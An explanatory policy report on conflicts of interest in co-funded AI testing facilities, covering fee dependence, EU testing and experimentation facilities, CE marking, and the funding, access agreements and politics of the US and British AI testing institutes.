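# Conflicts of interest when public bodies co-fund and profit from AI testing facilities

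## How a tester can come to depend on the firms it tests

An AI testing facility is a place, or sometimes only a team with computers, for trying out AI systems and recording what they do. It might check whether a diagnostic program misreads scans, whether a farm robot stops for a person in its path, or whether a chatbot will help someone plan an attack. Governments pay for many of these facilities, companies pay for some, and a growing number are co-funded by both. In the EU, for instance, public bodies co-fund the Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs), networks of sites where companies test AI products under realistic conditions. Some co-funded facilities must also earn part of their budget from the companies whose products they test.

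Suppose a ministry pays half the cost of an AI testing site and the site raises the rest in fees. A developer brings in a diagnostic program, and the site's engineers find a serious fault. They owe an accurate report to the hospital that is thinking of buying the program, and to its patients, but their employer also wants the developer to come back next year. The dispute over co-funded testing is about whether wanting repeat business changes what the engineers report, and which funding arrangements make that more or less likely.

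### Conflict of interest, bias and capture

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where many doctors and researchers have financial ties to drug companies. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines it as circumstances in which a secondary interest may unduly influence a judgment that should serve a primary one. For a tester, the primary interest is an accurate result, and the secondary interest may be fee income, a career or a favour to a colleague. Secondary interests are usually legitimate. A laboratory needs income to pay its staff, for example. They become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

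Under this definition, a conflict exists whether or not it biases anyone's judgment. To prove bias, someone would have to show that the tester's reports departed from what the evidence supported. The National Academies give several reasons for acting on a conflict without waiting for that proof. Outsiders can rarely reconstruct motives, because professional work consists of many small decisions. Results are also hard to judge, since most people who rely on a decision cannot assess it, and those who can may do so only after it has caused harm. Research also suggests that small gifts can influence decisions and that people may not notice the influence on themselves. AI testing also involves many small decisions, such as how many attempts to give a model at a task or whether to call a failure rate "low", so a tester's sincere assurance that the money made no difference is weak evidence.

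Under laboratory standards, a laboratory with paying clients can count as impartial if it deals with the conflict that their payments create. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory to keep looking for risks to its impartiality. Under the relevant clause, which Italy's accreditation body reproduces in its guidance (Accredia, 2022), these risks can arise from ownership, governance, personnel, shared resources, finances or contracts, but such relationships do not necessarily endanger impartiality. *Impartiality*, a lexicon entry from the US standards institute NIST, likewise allows for conflicts that the laboratory has resolved so that they do not harm its later work.

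Capture is a much stronger charge than a conflict of interest. A captured regulator or tester regularly serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a demanding standard for showing this. Whoever alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others could dispute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the move and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss think much of the literature shows only that capture is plausible. They cite an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney told a railroad president that the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, would come to share the railroads' view. Later writers repeatedly quoted the letter as evidence of capture, although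 it is only a prediction by one observer who may have had a stake in the matter. A site that earns fees from developers has a conflict of interest from the day it opens, but by the same standard that alone shows neither bias nor capture.

The requirement of intent doesn't fit testing well, though. If an evaluator tones down a report for fear of losing next year's contract, and nobody at the client has asked for anything, the result is biased but there has been no capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. Their distinction between weak and strong capture applies better. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. A biased test can also leave the public worse off than no test, because people act on the result.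 *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and went to another agency if one refused the top rating. Investors relied on the ratings, and some of the rated securities were backed by risky mortgages.

### Five routes of influence

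A tester can come to depend on the firms it tests through fees, company contributions, any surplus from testing, public stakes in the industry, and access to models. Several of these can apply at once, and fixing one often leaves the others in place.

Fees are the most obvious source of dependence. Where developers choose and pay their own evaluators, Kalkar and colleagues argue, an evaluator has a reason to be lenient to win repeat business. That reason grows stronger with revenue dependence, meaning how much the tester's budget would suffer if the firms it tests stopped paying or went elsewhere. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) mention benchmarks from other fields, under which a client threatens an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. They doubt that AI auditors could easily stay below those figures, because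 so few companies build the most advanced models. A tester would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each under 15%, and at least eleven to keep each under 10%.

It helps to pay testers the same amount whatever they find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal about evaluators who work inside AI companies, includes this among its minimum conditions, along with full editorial control for the evaluators. But Brundage and colleagues think that payment independent of results is not enough on its own, because an auditor may still suspect that its findings will affect whether it is hired again. User fees, which a public body charges the firms whose products it reviews, work somewhat differently. The US drug regulator has collected them since 1992. A drug company cannot take its US application to a rival agency, but part of the regulator's budget still depends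 on the industry as a whole.

Companies also support testers in ways that are not recorded as payment for a test, such as building grants, free computing and engineers on loan. The effect on a tester's independence depends largely on who can withdraw that support. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but computing credits from a provider as only partially so. Among the twelve African evaluation projects in the study, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data, funding and model access behind them were at most partially independent. This result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes being able to continue without a provider's approval.

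A tester can depend on a company even when the company cannot withdraw its money, because the money may run out. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, the outside body that hears appeals against its decisions on users' posts, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta for further funding. Staff can also have financial ties to the companies they test, since many experts on advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in a company from leading an audit of it. Joint funding can still work in principle. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, has committees that evaluate its projects independently of both sponsors.

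If a university or ministry can keep whatever a testing facility earns beyond its costs, it gains from each additional client, even when the engineers who run the tests earn fixed salaries and never see the accounts. Limiting the facility to recovering its costs removes the profit, but much of its dependence on client fees remains, because buildings, machines and permanent staff cost nearly as much in an empty month as in a busy one.

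Governments can also have a stake in the industry. A state that owns shares in an AI company loses money when a damaging report lowers their value, and an agency with a target for AI investment or adoption has a reason to dislike the same report. The second case is a mild form of dual mandate, the duty of one body both to promote an industry and to judge its safety. The British government combined the two aims in the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, launched in June 2026, which is supposed to build trust in AI and help the economy grow, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). The aims often agree, since buyers avoid products they distrust, but they conflict when a test exposes a fault in a product that the government hopes will succeed.

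A tester can depend on a developer for access to models even when no money changes hands. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation, which the developer can refuse under voluntary arrangements. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may therefore feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to the next model. Full public funding does not protect against this pressure. Governments can also restrict access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (October 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models before release to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced AI, and had since dropped the request. AISI's early access to American models had come to depend on the US government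 as well as on the companies.

### What the test is for

How much a tester's reliance on fees matters depends on who will use the result. Some tests help a developer improve a product. A company that wants to know why its robot drops boxes, for example, pays for the test and uses the result itself, so a flattering report would harm the client. Fees do little harm in that setting and may even help, since a client who gets useless advice will hire another tester.

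Other tests inform the public. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI with cars, which the US road safety agency crashes into walls, publishing the data. People who read such results did not commission the test and cannot repeat it. If the manufacturer chose and paid the tester, a lenient report would please the manufacturer and mislead everyone else. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on tests by the developers or by vendors they select. This is somewhat too strong, because government institutes also examine some models.

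A third group of tests determines whether a product may be sold. Wrongly passing a product puts an unsafe one on the market with official approval, while wrongly failing one can cost the developer a year's sales. The developer therefore has a stronger incentive to influence the tester than when the result is a published score, and a wrong result can do the public more harm.

The same funding arrangement can be harmless when tests are used for product development but a serious problem when they are used for public reports or market approval. A company may buy a private test to find faults, then quote the good results in its advertising or submit them to a regulator. If the facility set its prices and rules for confidential advice, customers and regulators would then be relying on results produced under rules that weren't designed to protect them.

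### An illustrative model

The simple model below uses invented figures to illustrate how fees and the risk of exposure have opposing effects on a tester. It does not estimate the behaviour of any real facility.

A tester has found a serious fault and can report it plainly or soften the wording. Let D be the added chance that the client leaves after a plain report, F the yearly fee and T the number of years of business lost. The expected cost of honesty is then D × F × T. Let p be the chance that somebody detects a softened report, and L the tester's loss if that happens, through fines, lost accreditation or the departure of other clients. The expected cost of softening is p × L. In purely financial terms, honesty pays when

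p × L ≥ D × F × T.

If D = 0.25, F = €200,000, T = 5 years and L = €2 million, the plain report costs the tester 0.25 × €200,000 × 5 = €250,000 in expected income. Dividing that by €2 million gives a break-even detection chance of 12.5%, or one softened report in eight. An authority could reach that figure with back-checks, which are independent repeat tests of a random sample of cases. It would have to repeat one test in eight if back-checks always exposed softening, or one in four if they exposed it half the time.

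The break-even chance rises with the client's fee. If the fee is €800,000 a year and everything else is unchanged, the break-even chance is 50%. At €1.6 million it reaches 100%, and above that, honesty would cost the tester more than dishonesty even if detection were certain. The break-even chance also depends on how much the tester saves when a client leaves. If losing a €200,000 client saves the tester €150,000 a year in staff time, the true loss is only €50,000 a year and the break-even chance falls to about 3%. A site with expensive machinery and permanent staff saves very little, so it loses nearly the whole fee.

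Pooled payment lowers the right-hand side of the inequality, the cost of a plain report. Firms pay into a common fund, which pays the testers, and someone other than the client assigns each tester. A client can no longer withhold its fee from a tester that displeases it, so the client-specific loss D × F × T drops to zero, and any real chance of detection makes a plain report the tester's better option. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat combined this kind of payment with back-checks.

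A pooled fund still leaves a tester partly dependent on the firms it tests if they can stop contributing. Suppose the fund pays a tester €1 million a year, and a harsh report adds two percentage points to the chance that the industry abandons the fund for five years. The tester's expected loss is then €100,000 and the break-even chance is 5%, lower than before. Pooling also doesn't secure access to the model, which the developer may still control.

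Honest reporting is more likely than the model suggests, because many testers would report the fault even at a loss, believing it their job, and because a reputation for strictness can attract clients who want results that others will believe. But the model also assumes that testers know when their reports are too lenient. The unconscious influence that the National Academies describe involves no calculation, and the threat of exposure affects it less predictably.

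Political pressure can affect even a tester that earns no fees. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models under voluntary agreements, has a public budget of $10 million a year. In November 2026, after the government had renamed the center, the Associated Press reported that it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that findings might be altered or toned down to suit the technology industry, while others thought closer ties to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

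## The EU's co-funded AI testing facilities

The EU and its member states jointly fund four testing and experimentation facilities (TEFs), each a network of test sites for one sector. AI-MATTERS covers manufacturing, TEF-Health covers health care, agrifoodTEF covers farming and food, and CitCom.ai covers cities. They started in January 2023 with budgets of €40 million to €60 million each, and the European Commission puts the total at over €220 million. Developers might use the sites to test a weeding robot on an experimental farm or a scan-reading program in a hospital.

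The TEFs accept products that work in the laboratory but are not yet ready for sale. Research funders place these products at technology readiness levels 6 to 8, on a scale where 1 is a basic principle and 9 is a system in normal production. The Commission set up the TEFs to bring trustworthy AI to market more efficiently and to encourage its use, so their staff mainly help developers.

### Where the money comes from

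Half of each TEF's budget comes from the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for putting digital technology into use. The other half comes from national or regional governments, other EU funds or the partners' own resources, according to the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network, a group of EU-backed advice centres. The European Commission's call for applications, *Cloud Data and TEF* (2022), set an indicative budget of €10 million for each "node" (a main site or a group of smaller sites working as one). The EU would pay up to €5 million of this over the life of the project, and the node had to secure the rest before applying.

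Some reports overstate the EU's share. SwissCore's *Testing facilities serving EU innovation* describes the €220 million as the Commission's contribution, in addition to national funding. The Commission's figures suggest that the €220 million includes both. TEF-Health's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, a copy of the Commission's answers to applicants, lists planned EU contributions of €30 million each for health, manufacturing and food and €20 million for cities. These add up to €110 million, and matching funds bring the total to €220 million.

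The matching money can be private. The Commission expected member states to provide the large majority of it, but also accepted money from the institution hosting a site or from an outside investor, who had to sign a letter committing the funds. Its answers include no rule against an investor that develops AI and might want its own products tested at the site. Perhaps no such investor has used this gap. The Health Data Hub's *TEF-Health Call #3* (2026), an invitation to small firms from the French public body that manages access to health data, names six countries as TEF-Health's national co-funders and mentions no companies.

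The EU pays its half partly in advance and the rest by reimbursing costs, so a node loses no EU money simply because a client dislikes a report. Equipment, software and staff qualify, but buildings do not, and the host has to provide them from other funds.

### How the pricing works

EU law restricts subsidies to companies because they can distort competition. A TEF that received public money and sold cheap tests to everyone would be subsidising its clients, including large ones that could afford to pay. The Commission's solution is to pass the subsidy on to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which are broadly firms with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. It works as follows:

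1. Each node draws up a price list, using market prices where a market exists.
2. A larger company pays the listed price.
3. An SME pays a reduced price or nothing. The discount counts as state aid to the SME, and the node records the amount and gives the firm a certificate for it.
4. The node declares any fee income to the Commission along with its costs.

If the listed price of a test is €40,000, a large manufacturer pays all of it. An SME that pays €10,000 receives €30,000 in state aid, and one that pays nothing receives €40,000.

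In a January 2026 call, the Health Data Hub offered SMEs free help with validation studies on French health data. The call relied on the EU's rule for small amounts of aid, so each applicant had to declare that it had not received more than €300,000 in state aid over the previous three fiscal years. At €40,000 a test, a firm with no other aid could have at most seven free tests under this limit. Capacity was also limited, so a jury ranked applicants on the novelty of the product, the medical need and whether the service could move the product up the readiness scale.

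While the grants last, SMEs that pay nothing for testing cannot pressure a facility by threatening to withhold fees. This removes the most direct way a facility could depend on a large group of its clients for revenue. Larger companies do pay, and a node could come to depend on a few of them. The TEFs do not appear to have published their fee income, so outsiders cannot tell how much nodes depend on these companies.

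The subsidy also has a good economic justification. Futurium's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, an article published on the Commission's discussion platform, points out that start-ups and SMEs often find realistic test sites scarce and expensive. A company with one robot cannot build a factory to test it in, and few small software firms could negotiate access to hospital data on their own. Without a TEF, many would probably test less rather than pay for a more independent test.

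Most of this testing is also for product development, where clients gain little from a flattering report. The subsidy may even make testers more candid, since an SME that has paid nothing has little leverage over them.

### What the TEFs are supposed to achieve

Even without fees, a tester can have reasons to please developers, because its funders may judge it by how developers fare. In its 2022 call, the European Commission said it would measure the manufacturing TEF by indicators that include the number of users, their satisfaction with the service, the number of products that reach market readiness and the percentage of those that obtain certification. It also included European industry's share of the world market for manufacturing AI. For the health TEF, the Commission counts products that have at least started the procedure for CE marking, the mark that allows many products to be sold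 in the EU, or that health providers have adopted.

If a node's engineers persuade a developer to abandon a dangerous product, the node can count the developer as a user, perhaps a satisfied one. It gets no credit for a product reaching the market, even though stopping this one may have been its most useful work that year. The health list includes benefits to patients and medical staff, which a dangerous product would not provide. But neither list has an indicator for accuracy, such as the number of serious faults found or the share of well-reviewed products that later failed.

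The pressure from these indicators is probably mild. They are ordinary measures for a programme that supports innovation, and the EU reimburses a node's costs whether or not its clients succeed. They could still matter when the Commission reviews a project or when governments decide whether to fund it again. TEF-Health also asks the tester and the client to fill in an evaluation form after each job. This is a sensible way to improve the service, but a client's opinion of the tester is poor evidence that the report was right, especially if the report was favourable.

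### What happens when the grants end

TEF-Health runs until 31 December 2027, according to *TEF-Health*, a page by EBRAINS, the research organisation that leads the project's work on business development. The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025* (2025) covers the last years of the EU's 2021–2027 budget and focuses on making existing projects sustainable. The Commission required applicants to provide a business plan showing how a TEF could continue once EU funding ran out, and the selected projects had to develop a plan for their long-term finances.

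According to the Commission's answers to applicants, a TEF's free services last only as long as the funded project. Afterwards the TEF may make a profit, which it should "ideally" reinvest in its facilities and services, so the partners can decide whether to do so. Reinvestment would still leave much of the conflict in place, because staff have a reason to want more clients if the surplus buys new equipment or pays for another post.

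The TEFs have published little about their future plans. TEF-Health's roadmap shows European operations continuing beyond the project from 2028, and Connected Automated Driving's *AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities for Smart Cities & Communities* (2026) describes the cities network as permanent. Neither source gives future prices, a target for fee income or a limit on how much of that income may come from one client.

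TEF-Health has €60 million for five years, half of it from the EU. The EU's share is therefore €6 million a year, or about €670,000 on average for each of its nine nodes. If national funders carry on and each node replaces the EU money with fees, a node would need at least eleven clients paying about €61,000 each to keep every client below 10% of its fee income, the stricter of the benchmarks that Brundage and colleagues mention. Many existing users are small firms used to paying little or nothing. A node that found one or two large clients instead would replace the EU money more easily but depend far more on those clients.

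This could soften if the next EU budget continues the subsidy, or if the partners shrink the service to what governments will pay for. Many of the partners are also large hospitals and universities, such as the Charité in Berlin and the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, which would survive the loss of every TEF client. Even there, the engineers who write the test reports may depend heavily on client revenue, because they might lose their jobs without it.

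### From test report to CE marking

Fee income would matter less if only the developer used the results. The Commission says that TEFs should not be seen as replacing certification bodies, and no TEF decides whether a product may go on sale. For many products, the manufacturer itself declares that the product complies with EU law. For riskier ones, including many medical devices, it first needs an assessment from a notified body, a private or public organisation that a national authority has approved to check compliance.

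TEF results can nonetheless influence these decisions. Nodes issue validation reports, which a manufacturer can include in its evidence to a notified body. The health TEF's tasks in the 2022 call also included helping products achieve CE marking, and TEF-Health's roadmap for 2026 and 2027 includes links with notified bodies and a model certification process for medical devices.

The Commission says that TEFs can also provide the equipment and technical setting for regulatory sandboxes, in which a public authority lets a developer test an AI system under supervision before selling it. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the authority then writes a report on what happened in the sandbox, and notified bodies must take this report positively into account. If a TEF ran the tests, its measurements could therefore influence a notified body that did not observe the tests. The European Union's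 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gives member states until 2 August 2027 to have at least one sandbox in operation.

TEFs must meet looser standards than this role would suggest. The Commission told applicants that expertise in ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard with the impartiality requirements described earlier, was welcome if useful for the sector, and left them to argue that their own methods would deserve trust. Some partners are national laboratories that very likely follow the standard anyway, but one node may produce its reports for developers under stricter rules than another.

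A testing facility may also have helped to design the study it analyses. The Health Data Hub offers SMEs extra services, which are writing a study's protocol, reviewing a protocol and analysing the data. A small firm may need all of them, but if the same organisation plans a study and analyses its data, a notified body should not treat the result as an outside check on the plan. The Health Data Hub and its clients settle the terms in a private contract, and TEF-Health assures applicants that they keep the intellectual property created during testing. Unless a contract forbids it, a developer could therefore show a regulator or customer its good results and leave out the bad ones.

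At least one TEF partner, France's national metrology and testing laboratory (LNE), also offers certification. LNE coordinates the French partners in the health, food and cities TEFs. Its subsidised TEF services include testing AI systems, helping to define a product's specifications, and certifying AI processes, functions and management systems. LNE says TEF services can lead to CE marking. On the page listing these services, it does not explain whether one client may buy both advice and certification, or how it separates the staff who provide them. TEF-Health's other partners include TÜV, a name shared by a group of German inspection companies.

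The AI Act separates advice from certification for notified bodies. Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the developer whose system it assesses. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing or marketing such systems, and it may not do consultancy or other work that could compromise its judgment. Helping a developer fix a product through a testing and experimentation facility (TEF) and then assessing that product would likely conflict with these rules.

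The July 2026 amendments allow notified bodies approved under older product laws, such as those for medical devices, to assess AI systems too if an authority has already checked them against the main requirements of Article 31, including independence. These bodies must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Act's requirements for AI in these products take effect on 2 August 2028, so the system is still largely untested.

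Article 31 applies to notified bodies, not to the TEFs. If a hospital tests a product and another partner in the same consortium assesses it, neither has checked its own work, but both belong to a project whose success the Commission measures partly by how many products start CE marking. The consortium could reduce this conflict by publishing which partners certify products and barring them from assessing any product the consortium has helped. TEF-Health does not appear to have published such a rule.

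The TEFs may be a smaller problem than ordinary certification. A manufacturer usually chooses and pays its notified body, and this arrangement gives an assessor the most reason to be lenient. Under the July 2026 amendments, the Commission instead chooses the notified body for any outside assessment required of some high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office, its AI regulator. These include certain systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body performs it badly. The developer still pays the body directly but can no longer choose a more lenient one.

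### Testing on behalf of the authorities

The AI Act also requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" (Article 84, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 84*). These will test AI for market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products already on sale, and will give independent technical advice when the authorities or the Commission ask for it. They are meant to support enforcement and strengthen member states' capacity for it, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 152 Establishment of Union structures to support the testing of AI*.

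| | TEFs | Notified bodies | Article 84 structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks for the test | Usually the developer | The developer, or the Commission for some systems | Public authorities |
| Who pays | The EU, governments and partners, plus fees from larger clients | The developer | The EU paid for the pilot |
| Main use of the result | Improving a product before sale | Deciding whether a product meets EU law | Checking products already on sale |

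A support structure that discovers a serious fault would have no commercial reason to soften its findings, because the developer is not its client. It could still come under pressure from the Commission, which designates it, or from governments that want a national company to succeed.

The Commission has made much less progress with these structures than with the TEFs. It began with a pilot. According to EuroAccess' *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2024), it offered €1.5 million and agreed to cover 100% of the costs, which it did not do for the TEFs. The pilot cost less than 1% of the TEFs' combined budget, although it was only meant to prepare for a permanent facility. In the call text, which DevelopmentAid's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2024) reproduces, the Commission asked for tested procedures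 and tools, training for the authorities and recommendations on a long-term facility. DevelopmentAid listed the contract as awarded by May 2025.

Article 84 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the July amendments did not change it. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced a permanent support structure. In July, the European Commission (2026) said it would invite bids to set up an EU capacity for evaluating advanced AI models, including their cybersecurity risks. It expects this capacity to be working in 2027 and to support the AI Office. It is unclear whether the capacity will count as a support structure under Article 84.

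The two systems may end up sharing laboratories. Europe has a limited number of institutions that can test medical AI or industrial robots, and the 2022 call already required the health TEF to cooperate with EU testing facilities that serve market surveillance authorities. A laboratory might help a developer with a product through a TEF one year and receive the same product from an authority the next. If it then found a fault, it would have to admit that it had missed it the first time. Sending the product to a laboratory in another country would avoid this but add some travel and delay.

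### Whether the results are biased

No published study appears to have measured bias in TEF results. The available evidence covers only the facilities' budgets, prices and aims. The Commission's indicators would not reveal bias either, because a developer who received an overly favourable report might well give the service a high score.

A study based on back-checks would be fairly easy to design, as long as the second laboratory did not know the first result or who had paid for it. If the original reports were milder than the repeats for clients who paid full price, but matched them for clients who paid nothing, fees would be a likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because larger companies may bring more mature products or ask for different tests.

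A better comparison would be before and after the grants end, because some SMEs that now pay nothing may then have to pay for the same services. Researchers could check whether the gap between original and repeat test results widened for those firms after 2027. They would need repeat tests from before the change, so the TEFs would have to start collecting them by 2027.

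## Government AI testing institutes in the United States and Britain

The American and British institutes that test advanced AI do not charge developers. Taxpayers fund both, so neither will have to replace expiring grants with client fees, as the EU's facilities may. But both depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and both belong to governments that want those developers to invest, hire and outdo foreign rivals.

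The American institute began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, and the latest name fits that order. Most documents about the center still use the name CAISI.

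### Testing by agreement

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. It signed the first two with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

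Under the agreements, a developer gives CAISI a model before public release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI's staff, sometimes with evaluators from other agencies, test it for abilities that matter to national security. They can test it in classified settings and may test it again after release.

Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses may still have the knowledge, and a user may later find wording that gets past the safeguards. Evaluators can measure what the model can do by testing a version with reduced safeguards. The developer normally controls access to that version, although anyone can buy access to the finished product.

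If a harsh CAISI report upsets a developer, the developer could send its next model later, allow five days of testing instead of twenty, or refuse to remove the safeguards. CAISI's income would stay the same, but its next report would be less thorough. An evaluator who cares about safety may therefore have a respectable reason to soften a report, since doing so could protect access to later models. There is no public sign that a developer has threatened CAISI in this way, but the unspoken pressure that Brundage and colleagues describe would leave little trace.

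Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also made CAISI industry's main contact in the US government for testing, joint research and best practice in commercial AI. A company that finds a dangerous flaw therefore knows whom to call, but CAISI also has to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it judges. NIST lists the aims of the agreements as sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements and helping the government understand AI capabilities and international competition. Unlike the US aviation regulator in the past, CAISI has no formal duty to promote its industry, but its parent, the Commerce Department, exists largely to help American business.

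The companies have also become political allies of the center that tests them. ABC News reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, when CAISI announced the May agreements, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called it the right home in government for evaluating AI and bringing companies together voluntarily. Developers may sincerely want a competent tester, and many safety advocates want one too. But if CAISI's growth depends partly on developers' lobbying, an angry developer could hurt its budget without having paid it a fee. This dependence is weaker than a contract would create, because Congress sets the budget and hears from many other people.

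CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek, whose developer is not one of its partners, and concluded that the model underperformed in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, among other areas. The conclusion may well be right, and outsiders can repeat much of the work because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. But the result suited both the American developers and the administration, so it is poor evidence of how CAISI would handle unfavorable findings about an American model.

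### CAISI's budget and the bills before Congress

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026. If each specialist cost $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and equipment (an invented figure), the full amount would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing. A tester this small depends more on developers. If it can't afford to build its own tools or run a model thousands of times, it may have to use the developer's tools and accept the developer's explanation of an odd result.

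Lawmakers have proposed very different increases in CAISI's funding. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would authorise $300 million for CAISI over fiscal years 2027–2029, according to Cybersecurity Dive, or an average of $100 million a year. A separate bill would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISI would need. Even if either bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

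The larger proposal has not become law. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released it on 4 June as a discussion draft, to gather comments before introducing a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). By July, its sponsors had turned part of it into a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act, with audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

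By 4 December, Trahan had published a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor, and other members of Congress had proposed two rival bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, with tests for advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. It is unclear whether any of the bills keeps the $300 million.

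| Bill | Who would examine models | How it would control them | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Published by Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before any release | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
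| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and power to block a model | Discussion draft with backers from both parties |

The bills would create different conflicts. Under the June draft, each large developer would have to hire an outside auditor certified by CAISI, and the auditor would report to CAISI. CAISI would still collect no fees, but the auditors would depend on developers to rehire them. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would not depend on developers for business, but they may come to see a company's problems as the company does because they would work inside it every day.

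Staff pay can also create a conflict of interest, because an evaluator on a government salary may hope for a much better-paid job at one of the companies being tested. The June draft would let CAISI hire technical experts above the usual federal pay limits, which would narrow the pay gap but not close it. The committee's bill caps the number of such experts. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment as well.

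Without waiting for Congress, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. If developers choose and pay these auditors themselves, the deadline will increase both the amount of outside testing in the United States and the number of testers who depend on fees.

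### The unpublished testing framework

In August 2026 the White House finished a framework for testing advanced models before release, which President Trump had ordered on 2 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the tests as voluntary checks on whether a model could carry out cyberattacks. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

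Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the group's case that the administration had not disclosed the framework's contents, the companies taking part or the legal basis, and that White House officials now decide whose models may reach the market and who may use them. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group calling the review a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

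The government refused to release anything on 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite an agreement with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its list of the 30 records, which come to 60 pages:

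- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it on grounds that include national security.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, discusses legal authority. The government treats it as confidential advice.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are emails and one letter telling AI developers which "trusted partners" the government had cleared to use a model before release. The government says it derived the names from developers' confidential customer lists.

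The last group gives Protect Democracy's argument some support. If the government approves a model's early customers, the developer has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with it, even in a voluntary scheme. But approving early customers is different from deciding whether a product may go on general sale, and the list does not prove that the government has done that. Hashim and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they write that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

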